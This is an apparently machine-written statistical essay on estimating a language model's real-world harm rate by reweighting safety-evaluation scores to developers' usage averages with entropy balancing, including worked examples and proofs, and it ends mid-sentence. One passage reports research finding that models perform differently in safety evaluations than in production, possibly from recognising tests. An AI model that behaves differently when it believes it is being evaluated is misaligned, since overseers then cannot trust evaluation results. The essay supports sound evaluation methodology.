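# Estimating a model's harm rate in deployment by reweighting safety evaluations to aggregate usage statistics

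## From an evaluation score to a harm rate among real prompts

In a safety evaluation of a language model, evaluators send the model a fixed set of prompts, grade each output, and report the share graded harmful. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), these scores help developers decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. But users send different prompts in different proportions, so the share of their prompts that lead to harmful output may be many times smaller than the score, or larger for a kind of harm that the test's writers neglected.

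Entropy balancing is a statistical method for using results from one mixture of cases to estimate the result for another. Jens Hainmueller introduced it in 2012 to make an untreated group of people comparable with a treated one. The analyst gives every case a weight, keeping the weights as close to equal as possible while making the weighted averages of certain features match values fixed in advance. Here the cases would be evaluation prompts, and the values would come from a developer's usage logs. Whether the weighted share of harmful outputs would then be a sound estimate of the harm rate in real use depends partly on mathematics and partly on how models and their users behave.

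The typical user of the method would be an evaluator outside the company. This evaluator has a set of curated prompts, with a grade for the model's output on each one, and can measure features of every prompt, such as topic, language, length or jailbreak wording (phrasing meant to get round a model's safeguards). The developer keeps users' prompts private and shares only usage averages, such as the percentage of prompts about health, the percentage in Spanish and the mean length in words. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) release only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a study from OpenAI, and explain that laboratories usually cannot share user conversations with outsiders. An evaluator could plausibly ask for topic shares, since Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an internal tool that already groups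 conversations into broad topic clusters to protect privacy.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe outside evaluators who often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. In October 2026, however, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A team with that much access might not need to work from averages. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has narrower access to OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its staff six weeks with raw reasoning traces, selected internal evaluations and transcripts of past training and evaluation runs, but does not list user conversations.

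### What curated sets are for

Evaluation sets differ from deployment traffic on purpose. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the prompts in the industry's pre-release evaluations as "intentionally selected to be difficult, high severity, or adversarial", and gives two goals for these evaluations. One is to see how a model responds under stress, in situations that hardly ever occur in deployment. The other is to learn more generally what a model does wrong, including how often it will do so in deployment.

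An unrepresentative set of prompts is the right tool for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing even one case, whereas a few hundred prompts aimed at the failure may produce many. OpenAI uses an alternative in which a new model answers prompts from recent real conversations. It says this method can measure failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, and it keeps targeted tests for anything rarer. An unrepresentative set is less suitable for estimating how often failures happen across all traffic, because people who build a set with particular failures in mind tend to pick contexts where those failures have happened before, so the score carries less information about their overall frequency.

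Other accounts from the laboratories are consistent with this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed evaluations as a way to measure known risks and discusses their external validity, meaning how far results hold outside the test, under a separate heading. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations says that evaluations typically test claims about what a model can do, how well safeguards hold, and how models compare under equal conditions. It does not list claims about how common a harm is in use. Public benchmarks are similar. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only risks that the designers had defined beforehand. Reweighting is therefore an attempt to estimate how common a harm is in use from data gathered for another purpose.

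### The target quantity

The goal is to estimate the harm rate in deployment traffic, μ*, which is the share of prompts sent to the deployed model that get an output counted as harmful under a fixed grading rule. This definition leaves several choices open, and two people who make them differently can get rates that differ by a factor of ten, even if they agree about everything the model does.

The harm rate here is per prompt, where a prompt is the user's latest message together with any conversation before it. Sheahan and Carroll also use this unit. They keep the earlier turns of a conversation, have the model write a new final turn, and grade that turn. The rate per conversation can be higher. If conversations have ten turns and each turn independently has a 0.1% chance of harm, about 1% of conversations contain a harmful turn.

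A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) separates the distribution of inputs that lead to harmful outputs from the distribution of outputs for any one input, and notes that evaluations commonly sample only one or a few outputs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) defines an expected unsafe rate over a stated distribution of harmful requests and samples several independent responses to each. Averaging the grades of several responses does not change μ* and measures each prompt's contribution more precisely. Counting a prompt as harmful when any of its responses is harmful changes the quantity being estimated. For example, a prompt with a 1% chance of harm per response has a 63% chance of at least one harmful response in a hundred.

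An evaluator who receives usage averages also needs to know which population and dates they cover. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set a good example of describing the population in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Their production traffic consists of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5-series models from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. It excludes temporary chats, employees, the Enterprise product, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and API requests, and they say that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. Averages from one product are a poor guide to another, and a new tool, product change or world event can alter what people ask. Averages published before a model's release necessarily describe its predecessor's traffic.

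The grading rule must be the same for evaluation and deployment prompts, including deployment prompts that nobody will ever grade. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* grades the visible reasoning as well as the final answer, because a refusal can follow harmful reasoning. It does not count a missing answer as a successful refusal. Sheahan and Carroll use a language model as judge, with 19 categories of bad behaviour, and run the tested models with all of OpenAI's safeguards in place. Testing a model without safeguards gives an estimate of how often the model alone would do harm on deployment prompts, which is likely to be higher than the rate users see if the deployed system uses filters.

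### Notation and the weighting identity

Let x stand for the measured features of a prompt and Y for the outcome, 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. (With several responses per prompt, Y is the harmful fraction.) Following Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, an asterisk marks the target population. Features have distribution f(x) in the evaluation set and f*(x) in deployment traffic, and E and E* are the averages over the two. The density ratio

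w(x) = f*(x) / f(x)

is how much more common a prompt with features x is in traffic than in the evaluation set. Write h(x) for the harm rate among evaluation prompts with features x. If h(x) also holds in deployment, then, summing over every kind of prompt,

μ* = Σ f*(x) h(x) = Σ f(x) w(x) h(x) = E[w(X)Y].

The right-hand side is an average over evaluation prompts alone. All the information about deployment sits in w.

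In an invented example, jailbreak wording appears in 60% of an evaluation set but only 1% of traffic. The model gives harmful output to 10% of prompts with such wording and to 0.2% of the rest. The evaluation score is therefore 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.2%, or about 6.1%. The density ratio is 0.01/0.6 = 1/60 for jailbreak prompts and 0.99/0.4 = 2.475 for the others. Weighting by it gives a harm rate in traffic of 0.1% + 0.198%, or about 0.3%. Here one published share is enough to determine the density ratio. If language were added as a second feature, the separate shares of jailbreak wording and Spanish would not be enough, because they don't show how often the two occur together.

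### Exchangeability and positivity

The identity requires two assumptions. A café needs the same two if it tests a new soup on volunteers and then reweights their answers by age to match its customers.

Exchangeability means that prompts with the same measured features have the same expected harm rate in the evaluation set and in deployment:

E(Y | X = x) = E*(Y* | X* = x) for every x found in traffic.

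In the café, a thirty-year-old volunteer must be as likely to enjoy the soup as a thirty-year-old customer. If people volunteered because they love soup, matching on age will not correct for that. Sheng and colleagues make a slightly stronger assumption, that the whole distribution of the outcome given the features is the same in both groups. For a yes-or-no grade, the two assumptions are equivalent because the average determines the distribution.

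Reweighting assumes that prompts with the same features have the same harm rate in evaluation and in deployment, which is a strong assumption for safety evaluations. A red-teamer (someone paid to provoke failures) and a worried parent may each write a 40-word English prompt about medication, but the red-teamer chose words that tend to get harmful responses. Unless some feature captures that difference, reweighting treats the two prompts as alike even though their harm rates differ. The model can also behave differently in evaluation than in deployment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. This gap may come from what models think a test is about.

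Positivity means that every kind of prompt found in deployment has a chance of appearing in the evaluation set:

f(x) > 0 wherever f*(x) > 0.

If a fifth of the café's customers are over seventy and no volunteer could be, there are no answers from that group to weight up. An evaluation set made only of single questions has the same gap if traffic includes long coding sessions. The evaluation set must cover the prompts that occur in traffic, but it can also include prompts that never do. Their density ratio is zero, so the identity still holds.

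There is a tradeoff between the two assumptions. Measuring more features makes it more plausible that prompts with the same features are alike, but it also divides traffic into narrower categories, some of which the evaluation set will lack.

### Estimators that need the logs

Sheng and colleagues describe three standard ways to estimate μ* under these assumptions. All three use the n evaluation items and the features of individual prompts from deployment, x₁*, …, xₘ*.

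The regression estimator uses a model of harm given features, Ê(Y | X = x), fitted on the evaluation set. The analyst applies it to each deployment prompt and averages the m predictions. Usage averages generally cannot replace the prompts. For example, if the risk of harm climbs steeply beyond 300 words, traffic consisting only of 200-word prompts has a different harm rate from traffic split evenly between 10-word and 390-word prompts, even though the mean length is the same. The analyst can compute the average prediction from the developer's published averages only when the fitted model is linear in the features those averages cover.

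The weighting estimator puts an estimate of w(x) into the identity. One common route is to train a classifier to tell deployment prompts from evaluation prompts. Its odds, rescaled for the sizes of the two samples, give the density ratio:

w(x) = (n/m) × P(deployment | x) / P(evaluation | x).

The classifier needs examples of both classes, and the outside evaluator has only one.

The augmented estimator combines the two. It takes the average regression prediction over deployment prompts and adds a weighted average of the regression's errors on the evaluation set:

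(1/m) Σ Ê(Y | X = xⱼ*) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) {yᵢ − Ê(Y | X = xᵢ)}.

The doubly robust estimator converges to μ* if either the regression or the density-ratio model is correct, but it needs the data that both models require. A developer could run any of the three methods in-house, but one with access to the logs can grade a sample of real outputs and skip the reweighting. An outsider could substitute WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 shared with users' consent, but would then be estimating the harm rate for WildChat's users. Entropy balancing remains a candidate because the averages are the only deployment data it needs.

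### What it means for a curated set to grow

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the samples grow. It is easy to picture the deployment sample growing, since the developer can compute the usage averages from more and more logged prompts. This is harder to picture for the evaluation set, because the theory treats its items as independent draws from f, when in fact people wrote them or picked them out of larger collections.

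f is best read as describing the procedure that produces the evaluation's items. Growing the evaluation then means writing or drawing more items under the same curation rules, with the same instructions to writers, sources, filters, and quotas per topic. If a second team adds items under different instructions, f changes and so does w, but μ* does not.

On this reading, some ways of enlarging the evaluation set add little information. A thousand paraphrases of ten seed prompts are closer in value to ten draws than to a thousand. Sampling a hundred responses to each prompt measures the model's behaviour on those prompts more precisely but adds no new prompts. A larger set also doesn't correct for flaws in the rules for writing prompts. If the rules require writers to keep only the most provocative version of each question, and no feature records how provocative a prompt is, the estimate will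 converge on the wrong harm rate as the set grows.

### The nearest published work

No known published study has applied entropy balancing to language-model safety evaluations with usage averages alone. Evidence on whether it would work has to come from mathematical theory, medical data, and language-model studies that used other methods.

The choice of weights can matter a good deal. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) tried 100,000 random weightings of benchmark items. On three tests of language understanding, a model's measured performance moved by up to 10%, and on one of these, ANLI, about half the weightings reversed the order of the top two models. But the weights were arbitrary, and the tests measured ability rather than harm.

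The most similar method, proposed by Yu and colleagues, multiplies a model's failure rate in each category of harm by that category's prevalence in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, they took refusal rates from the benchmark AIR 2024 and prevalences from WildChat. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, a twofold difference. Self-harm requests make up about 5 in 10,000 WildChat queries and hateful or toxic ones about 14, so the estimated frequencies of these failures are roughly 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries.

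This calculation reweights on one feature, the category, and it requires exchangeability within each category. For example, the model must be as likely to refuse a self-harm request from AIR 2024 as one typed by a WildChat user. That is doubtful, because benchmark authors write requests that plainly break the rules, while real users are often vaguer. The calculation also counts every response other than a refusal as harmful, and it omits any harm from prompts outside the listed categories.

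## Theory: how entropy balancing turns usage averages into weights

Yu and colleagues used only one feature, so they had no choice of weights. With two or more features, many sets of weights reproduce the same averages, and entropy balancing is a rule for choosing one of them.

### From treated and control groups to new populations

*Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* (Hainmueller, 2012) tested the method on data from a US job training programme, with 185 participants and a comparison group of 15,992 people from a population survey. After the programme, the participants earned $8,506 less than the comparison group because they had been much poorer to begin with, although a randomised trial had found that the programme raised earnings by $1,794. Hainmueller weighted the survey group to match the participants on 52 averages, built from features such as age, schooling and past earnings, and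 then estimated a gain of $1,571. *ebalance* (Hainmueller and Xu, 2013), a paper on software for the method, matched 60 averages and estimated a gain of $1,761. Both estimates are close to the trial's, but this may be partly luck, since their 95% confidence intervals run from a few hundred dollars or less to about $3,000.

The weights in this example depend on the participants only through their averages, and Hainmueller and Xu's software also lets a user enter target averages for a single sample. Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to clinical trials, whose patients often differ from the people doctors will treat, in *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing*. They note that the means and standard deviations the method needs often appear in "Table 1" of a medical paper. Medical statisticians had already reached the same weights through matching-adjusted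 indirect comparison, which companies use to compare their own trial with a competitor's published results. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2020) proved in *Equivalence of entropy balancing and the method of moments* that the two methods give identical weights.

Much of this medical work estimates a difference between two treatments, so a feature that raises outcomes equally under both cancels out. A harm rate is a single average, so nothing cancels, and the evaluator has to account for every feature that affects harm and differs between the evaluation set and traffic. The formulation below comes from Sheng and colleagues, who study this harder case.

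### The optimisation problem

Let Φ(x) be the list of features whose averages the developer has published, φ* the list of those averages, and pᵢ the weight on evaluation item i. Entropy balancing chooses the weights that

minimise Σ n·pᵢ·log(n·pᵢ)

subject to pᵢ > 0, Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢ Φ(xᵢ) = φ*.

The estimated harm rate is then Σ pᵢ yᵢ, the weighted share of harmful outputs. The product n·pᵢ is the ratio of item i's weight to an equal weight of 1/n, and it takes the place of the density ratio w(xᵢ). The sum is zero when all weights are equal, because every logarithm is then zero, and positive otherwise. It equals n times the relative entropy between the chosen weights and equal ones.

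A feature can be anything the evaluator can compute for each item. For a yes/no property such as "written in Spanish", the average is a share. *Entropy balancing as an estimation command* (Jann, 2021) explains that the method can also match other summaries if the evaluator adds columns to the data. To match the spread of prompt lengths as well as their mean, the evaluator adds a column of squared lengths. To match how two features vary together, the evaluator adds a column with their product. In each case, the developer must publish the corresponding figure.

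### Exponential weights and the dual problem

Lagrange's method turns a problem with constraints into one without them by adding a multiplier for each constraint. With a multiplier λₖ for each feature and ν for the total weight, the expression to minimise is

L = Σ n·pᵢ·log(n·pᵢ) − n λ·{Σ pᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − φ*} − n ν {Σ pᵢ − 1},

where λ·Φ means λ₁Φ₁ + λ₂Φ₂ and so on. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero and dividing by n gives

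log(n·pᵢ) + 1 − λ·Φ(xᵢ) − ν = 0.

So n·pᵢ is a constant times exp{λ·Φ(xᵢ)}. Because the weights sum to one,

pᵢ = exp{λ·Φ(xᵢ)} / Σₗ exp{λ·Φ(xₗ)}.

The exponential makes every weight positive. Items with the same features get the same weight, and having yes/no feature k multiplies an item's weight by exp(λₖ), whatever its other features are.

It remains to find λ. Substituting these weights back into the problem leaves what mathematicians call its dual, which has no constraints:

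minimise D(λ) = log Σ exp{λ·(Φ(xᵢ) − φ*)}.

An evaluation with 400 items and two usage averages now has two unknowns instead of 400. Jann shows that the slope of D along each λₖ equals the current weighted average of feature k minus its target. At the minimum all the slopes are zero, so every weighted average matches its target. D is convex (bowl-shaped) because its second derivatives form the weighted covariance matrix of the features. The software therefore can't get stuck in a separate local minimum, and the solution is unique as long as no feature duplicates a combination of others.

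Hainmueller's software uses a version of Newton's method, which divides the remaining mismatch by the curvature to set how far λ moves. Hainmueller and Xu report that the job training problem, which has 60 averages and nearly 16,000 records to weight, took about 2.9 seconds on a desktop computer.

Outside evaluators can also use the dual in place of the classifier they cannot train. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, show that entropy balancing fits the same kind of model as a logistic regression classifier but with a different loss function. That loss depends on deployment traffic only through φ*, so the usage averages are enough to fit the model.

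*The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) explains that the fitted weights balance the chosen features even if the weighting model is wrong. A perfect match to the usage averages is therefore no evidence that the harm estimate is right.

### A worked example with four cells

Suppose an evaluation set has 400 items and two yes/no features, A (a dangerous subject) and B (jailbreak wording). 100 items have both features, 100 have only A, 100 have only B, and 100 have neither. The model produces harm on 20 of the items with both features and on none of the other 300 items, so the raw harm rate is 20/400, or 5%. In the developer's logs, 10% of prompts have A and 10% have B.

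Write a for exp(λ_A) and b for exp(λ_B). Before rescaling, an item with neither feature has weight 1, an item with only A has weight a, an item with only B has weight b, and an item with both has weight ab. The weighted share of A is

(100a + 100ab) / (100 + 100a + 100b + 100ab) = a / (1 + a),

because the factor 100(1 + b) cancels. Setting this to 0.1 gives a = 1/9, and the same argument gives b = 1/9. The unscaled weights add up to 100 × (1 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/81), or about 123.46. Dividing each one by that total gives the final weights.

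| Cell | Items | Harmful | Unscaled weight | Final weight pᵢ | Multiple of equal weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 20 | 1/81 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 1% |
| A only | 100 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.0009 | 0.36 | 9% |
| B only | 100 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.0009 | 0.36 | 9% |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.0081 | 3.24 | 81% |

The shares for A add up to 1% + 9% = 10%, as required, and so do those for B. Newton's method finds the weights in a few steps. Equal weights put A at 50%, and successive full steps bring it to 16.8%, 11.0% and 10.04%, while λ_A approaches −log 9, or about −2.197.

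Each of the 20 harmful items has weight 0.0001, so the estimated harm rate is 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002, or 0.2%, which is 1/25 of the raw rate.

Unequal weights usually cost precision, and the common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, 1/Σpᵢ². With equal weights it is n. Here

Σpᵢ² = 100 × (0.0081² + 0.0009² + 0.0009² + 0.0001²) = 0.006724,

and 1/0.006724 is about 149. By this measure the 400 weighted items are worth about 149 equally weighted ones.

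Effective sample size is a fair guide to precision only if outcomes vary about equally in every cell, and in this example all the harm is in one cell. The evaluation set contains 20 harmful cases, whereas a random sample of 149 real prompts with a harm rate of 0.2% would contain none about three times in four. If prompts with both features are 1% of traffic, the standard error of the estimate is 1% × √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 0.04 percentage points, compared with about 0.37 for the random sample. The estimate is more precise, despite the low effective sample size, because dangerous prompts were deliberately collected.

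The 1% comes from the entropy criterion. The two usage averages are compatible with any overlap between A and B from 0% to 10% of traffic, and a different criterion would give a different figure. Phillippo and colleagues suggest that weights chosen to maximise the effective sample size would probably be of more practical interest than weights closest to equal in entropy. For a rare harm, those weights could give a poor estimate. In the example, non-negative weights can achieve an effective sample size of at most about 152, which requires giving no weight to items with both features and makes the estimated harm rate zero. If the analyst allowed negative weights, those items would get −15% of the total weight and the estimated harm rate would be −3%.

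### Raking and post-stratification

Survey statisticians use raking to solve a similar problem. A pollster may know how many adults are in each age group and how many live in each region, but not how many in each age group live in each region. The pollster scales the respondents' weights until the age groups match the population totals, then scales them again until the regions match. The second adjustment usually disturbs the first, so the pollster repeats the cycle until both match. Fienberg's *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* reports that Deming and Stephan first proposed the procedure in 1940, and gives a simple geometrical proof that it converges.

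When the usage statistics are marginal shares, meaning the overall share of each feature taken separately, entropy balancing from equal weights gives the same weights as raking. In the four-cell example, raking multiplies the weight of every item with A by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and of every other item by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, then does the same for B. Items with both features get 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 times their original weight, items with one feature get 0.36 times and items with neither get 3.24 times, as in the table. One pass is enough because A and B are unrelated in this evaluation set.

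Raking preserves the odds ratio between the features, which measures how strongly they are associated. After weighting, the ratio is (1% × 81%)/(9% × 9%) = 1, the same as before. So the estimate that 1% of traffic has both features comes partly from the curators' decision to write 100 items of each kind, which has nothing to do with users.

Post-stratification removes this dependence by using the share of every cell. Suppose the developer also reports that 4% of prompts have both features. The other three cells must then hold 6%, 6% and 84% of prompts, and the estimated harm rate is 4% × 20%, or 0.8%. That is four times the raking estimate, though the marginal shares are the same. Entropy balancing gives the same estimate as post-stratification if the evaluator adds the product of A and B as a third feature.

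Post-stratification is difficult because it uses so many cells. Ten yes/no features have ten marginal shares but 1,024 cells, and an evaluation set of ordinary size will have no items in many of those cells. A developer may also hesitate to publish figures for very small groups of users.

Entropy balancing can also match quantities that are not shares, such as mean length. It belongs to a broader family of methods called calibration, which Deville and Särndal (1990) describe in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*. In calibration, the analyst picks a measure of distance between old and new weights and a set of equations that the new weights must satisfy. Entropy balancing uses relative entropy as the distance.

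### When no weights exist

Reweighting cannot match every set of usage averages. If the longest evaluation item has 200 words, no weighting can produce a mean of 300. More generally, each item can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its features. Every weighted average of these points lies within their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. A solution with all weights positive exists only if the usage averages φ* lie strictly inside the hull.

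In the four-cell example, the points are the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the target (0.1, 0.1) is inside. If the reported share of jailbreak wording were 0%, the target would be on the edge of the square. Items with B would then need a weight of exactly zero, which the exponential formula approaches only as λ_B goes to minus infinity. Rounding can cause this problem, since a published 0% may stand for 0.4%. Rounding can also make the averages inconsistent. If every prompt has exactly one topic but the rounded topic shares add up to 101%, no weights can match them all, and the evaluator has to rescale the shares.

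Target averages can be impossible to match together even when each one is within its feature's range. If every item in the evaluation set had at least one of the two features, the weighted shares of A and B would always add up to at least 100%. No weights could bring both down to 10%, although each feature ranges from 0 to 1. Hainmueller and Xu's software warns users about targets outside the range of the data, but a feature-by-feature range check would miss this case, and the user would find out when the algorithm failed to converge.

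Larger evaluation sets make failure less likely. Zhao and Percival prove that if the two populations overlap fully, then as the sample grows, the probability that a solution exists approaches 1 and Σpᵢ² goes to zero, so the effective sample size grows without limit. The number of items needed may rise steeply with the number of features K. Their rough bound grows like K × 3ᴷ, though they note it can be greatly improved.

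A target can also be inside the hull but so close to the edge that a few items carry most of the weight. Hainmueller warns that this raises the variance of the estimate and makes it depend heavily on those items. By default, the method's current R package flags a fit if the effective sample size is below 30% of the items or the weight ratio is above 10, according to its manual, *Entropy Reweighting to Create Balanced Samples* (Hainmueller and Lal, 2026). The four-cell example passes both checks, with an effective sample size of 37% of the items and a weight ratio of 3.24.

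### Approximate balance and capped weights

If no weights match the targets exactly, or only extreme weights do, an evaluator can match the targets approximately instead. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* (2022) suggests approximate balance to keep the problem solvable, and cites earlier work showing that allowing small imbalances lets an analyst include more features.

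When harms are rare, a small imbalance can greatly change the estimated harm rate. Suppose the evaluator in the four-cell example lets the shares of A and B miss their targets by up to two percentage points. Both shares become 12%, because that is closer to equal weighting, and the share with both features becomes 12% × 12% = 1.44%. The effective sample size rises 8%, from 149 to 161, while the estimated harm rate rises 44%, from 0.2% to 0.29%.

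Another remedy is to cap the largest weights. Hainmueller's version trims them only as far as it can while keeping the averages exact. In the example, A and B are at 10% each, so at least 80% of the weight must go to items with neither feature, and the largest weight can fall only from 3.24 to 3.2 times an equal one. At 3.2, the items with both features get no weight and the estimated harm rate is zero. A cruder cap at 3, followed by rescaling so that the weights again sum to one, distorts the estimate much less. It gives a harm rate of 0.21%, with A and B slightly off target at 10.6%.

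The evaluator could also match fewer quantities. A medical comparison from 2026, *Comparative efficacy and safety of olezarsen versus volanesorsen for familial chylomicronemia syndrome*, matched the means of its continuous features but not their variances. The disease is rare and the trials were small, so matching variances too might have made the results depend on a few patients. Leaving the variances unmatched may have allowed some difference between the two groups to remain.

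Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, give a more general argument for stopping short of a full match. They study prediction models trained on one population and adjusted to summaries from another. They assume that the two populations differ by many small random shifts, which can also change how outcomes depend on features. Under this assumption, in large samples, a partial adjustment of the best size has an average squared error no larger than entropy balancing has. But the differences between a safety evaluation set and deployment traffic are mostly not random. Curators deliberately include a higher share of dangerous prompts than deployment traffic has, and a partial adjustment would leave some of that excess in the estimate.

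## Theory: the two conditions that make the estimate consistent

Matching the usage averages is not enough to make an estimate right, since the four-cell example gave an estimate of 0.2% or 0.8% from the same separate shares. Hainmueller proposed entropy balancing without stating when its estimate approaches the truth. Zhao and Percival proved that it does if either of two conditions holds. This surprised them because the method does not explicitly model the outcome or how cases end up in one group or the other.

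Their proof concerned the average effect of a treatment on the people who received it. Josey and colleagues showed that the same property holds when carrying a trial's results over to a new population. Sheng and colleagues state it for a single average outcome in a population for which only summary statistics are available, and a harm rate in deployment traffic is an average of this kind. Given exchangeability and positivity, the estimate Σ pᵢyᵢ is consistent for μ* if at least one of these equations holds:

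h(x) = β₀ + β·Φ(x)  (linear harm)

log w(x) = a₀ + a·Φ(x)  (log-linear density ratio)

Linear harm means that each matched feature adds a fixed amount to the chance of harm, whatever else the prompt contains. A log-linear density ratio means that each feature multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor, again whatever else the prompt contains. The evaluator does not need to know the coefficients or which equation is true.

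### Proof when harm is linear

Write each item's grade as the harm rate for its features plus an error:

yᵢ = β₀ + β·Φ(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

The errors average zero among items with the same features. The weights sum to one and match the usage averages, so

Σ pᵢyᵢ = β₀ + β·φ* + Σ pᵢεᵢ.

By exchangeability, the same line gives the harm rate in traffic, and averaging it over traffic gives μ* = β₀ + β·φ*. The estimate therefore differs from μ* only by Σ pᵢεᵢ. This term averages zero, because the weights depend on the items' features and not on their grades. A yes-or-no grade has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the whole term is at most Σpᵢ²/4, which shrinks to zero as the evaluation set grows. (If the usage averages come from a sample of logs, their sampling error adds another term, which vanishes as that sample grows.)

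In this proof, Zhao and Percival use positivity to show that, as the sample grows, the weights eventually exist and Σpᵢ² goes to zero. Positivity also lets an evaluator with enough data check whether the linear relationship holds for every kind of prompt that users send. Without positivity, the estimate can still be right, but only if the relationship happens to hold for prompts that nobody has tested.

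In the four-cell example, the estimate is correct when harm is linear, even though the weights get the overlap wrong for most kinds of traffic. Suppose the model produced harm on 10% of prompts with only a dangerous subject (A), 10% of prompts with only jailbreak wording (B), 20% of prompts with both, and none of the rest. If A and B each appear in 10% of traffic, the true rate is 2% whatever their overlap, because a prompt with both features adds as much expected harm as one prompt with only A and one with only B. The entropy balancing estimate is 1% × 20% + 9% × 10% + 9% × 10%, which is also 2%.

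### Proof when the density ratio is log-linear

As the samples grow, n·pᵢ approaches a function π(x) of the features. This function is proportional to exp{λ·Φ(x)} for some λ and satisfies E[π(X)] = 1 and E[π(X)Φ(X)] = φ*.

If log w(x) is linear in Φ(x), the density ratio has the same exponential form. It also satisfies the same constraints:

E[w(X)] = Σ f(x) · f*(x)/f(x) = Σ f*(x) = 1,

E[w(X)Φ(X)] = Σ f*(x)Φ(x) = φ*.

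Only one function of this form can satisfy them, because the dual problem has a single solution. So π = w, and the estimate converges to E[w(X)Y], which equals μ* by the weighting identity. This holds no matter how harm depends on the features.

Cancelling f(x) in this proof requires positivity. If a tenth of traffic consists of prompts that could never appear in the evaluation set, the sum over evaluation prompts covers only nine-tenths of traffic, so E[w(X)] is 0.9 and the proof fails.

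Conversely, the condition requires every kind of prompt in the evaluation set to occur at least occasionally in traffic, because w(x) is an exponential and so is never zero. Zhao and Percival's overlap assumption is also two-sided. The weighting identity still holds if the evaluation set includes contrived prompts that no user would send, but such prompts can prevent log w(x) from being linear. An evaluator who knows of them can delete them before weighting.

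### How one missing interaction breaks both conditions

The augmented estimator, which combines a regression with a density-ratio model, is doubly robust in the ordinary sense. Its two models can use different features, so an interaction left out of one may still be in the other. Entropy balancing uses one list of features, Φ, for both conditions. In a 2015 conference talk, *Primal-dual Covariate Balance and Minimal Double Robustness via Entropy Balancing*, Zhao and Percival called this property "minimal" double robustness.

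In Hainmueller's original setting this is a mild restriction, because the analyst has individual records for both groups and can add any feature to the list. Sheng and colleagues point out that an analyst working from published summaries can't do this. The developer's choice of averages determines the form of the weights, so they can't include an interaction between features that the developer left out.

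Return to the original four-cell example, in which only prompts with both features lead to harm, and suppose that 8% of traffic has both.

| Cell | Harm rate | Share of traffic | Share after entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| A only | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| B only | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| Neither | 0% | 88% | 81% |
| Overall harm rate | | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Each feature still appears in 10% of traffic, so the usage averages, the weights and the estimate don't change, but the true harm rate is now eight times the estimate. Harm is not linear in A and B, because neither feature affects it alone. The density ratio is not log-linear either. It is 3.52 for items with neither feature and 0.08 for items with only one. If each feature multiplied the ratio by a fixed factor, the ratio would be about 0.002 for items with both, but it is 0.32.

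More data does not correct an estimate that converges to the wrong rate. Increasing the evaluation from 400 items to 40,000 in the same proportions reduces the standard error from 0.04 percentage points to 0.004, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19% to 0.21%. Sheng and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal around its own limit whether or not that limit is the true rate, so an evaluator cannot tell from a narrow interval whether the estimate is converging to the true rate.

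No other estimator could recover the true harm rate from the same figures. The overlap between the two features could be anywhere from 0% to 10% of traffic. If harm occurs only on prompts with both features, at a rate of 20%, the overall harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 2%.

A formula for the limiting error makes the role of the two conditions plain. For any β₀ and β,

limit of the estimate − μ* = E[{π(X) − w(X)} × {h(X) − β₀ − β·Φ(X)}].

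Subtracting the line changes nothing, because π and w give the features the same averages. The first factor is the error in the weights, and the second is the departure of harm from a straight line. If either factor is zero for every prompt, the error is zero. In the example, the weights give prompts with both features a share 7 percentage points too low, and the harm rate for those prompts is 20 points above the line through the other cells. The error is therefore 7% × 20%, or 1.4 points. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, derive a similar formula for opinion polls, in which the bias from an interaction depends on how badly the weights match it and how strongly it affects the answer.

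### Why a regression correction adds nothing

An evaluator might hope to get a second line of defence by fitting a regression of harm on the features and using it to correct the weighted estimate. If the regression is linear, ĝ(x) = b₀ + b·Φ(x), the usage averages are enough to compute its mean over traffic, which is b₀ + b·φ*. The augmented estimate is then

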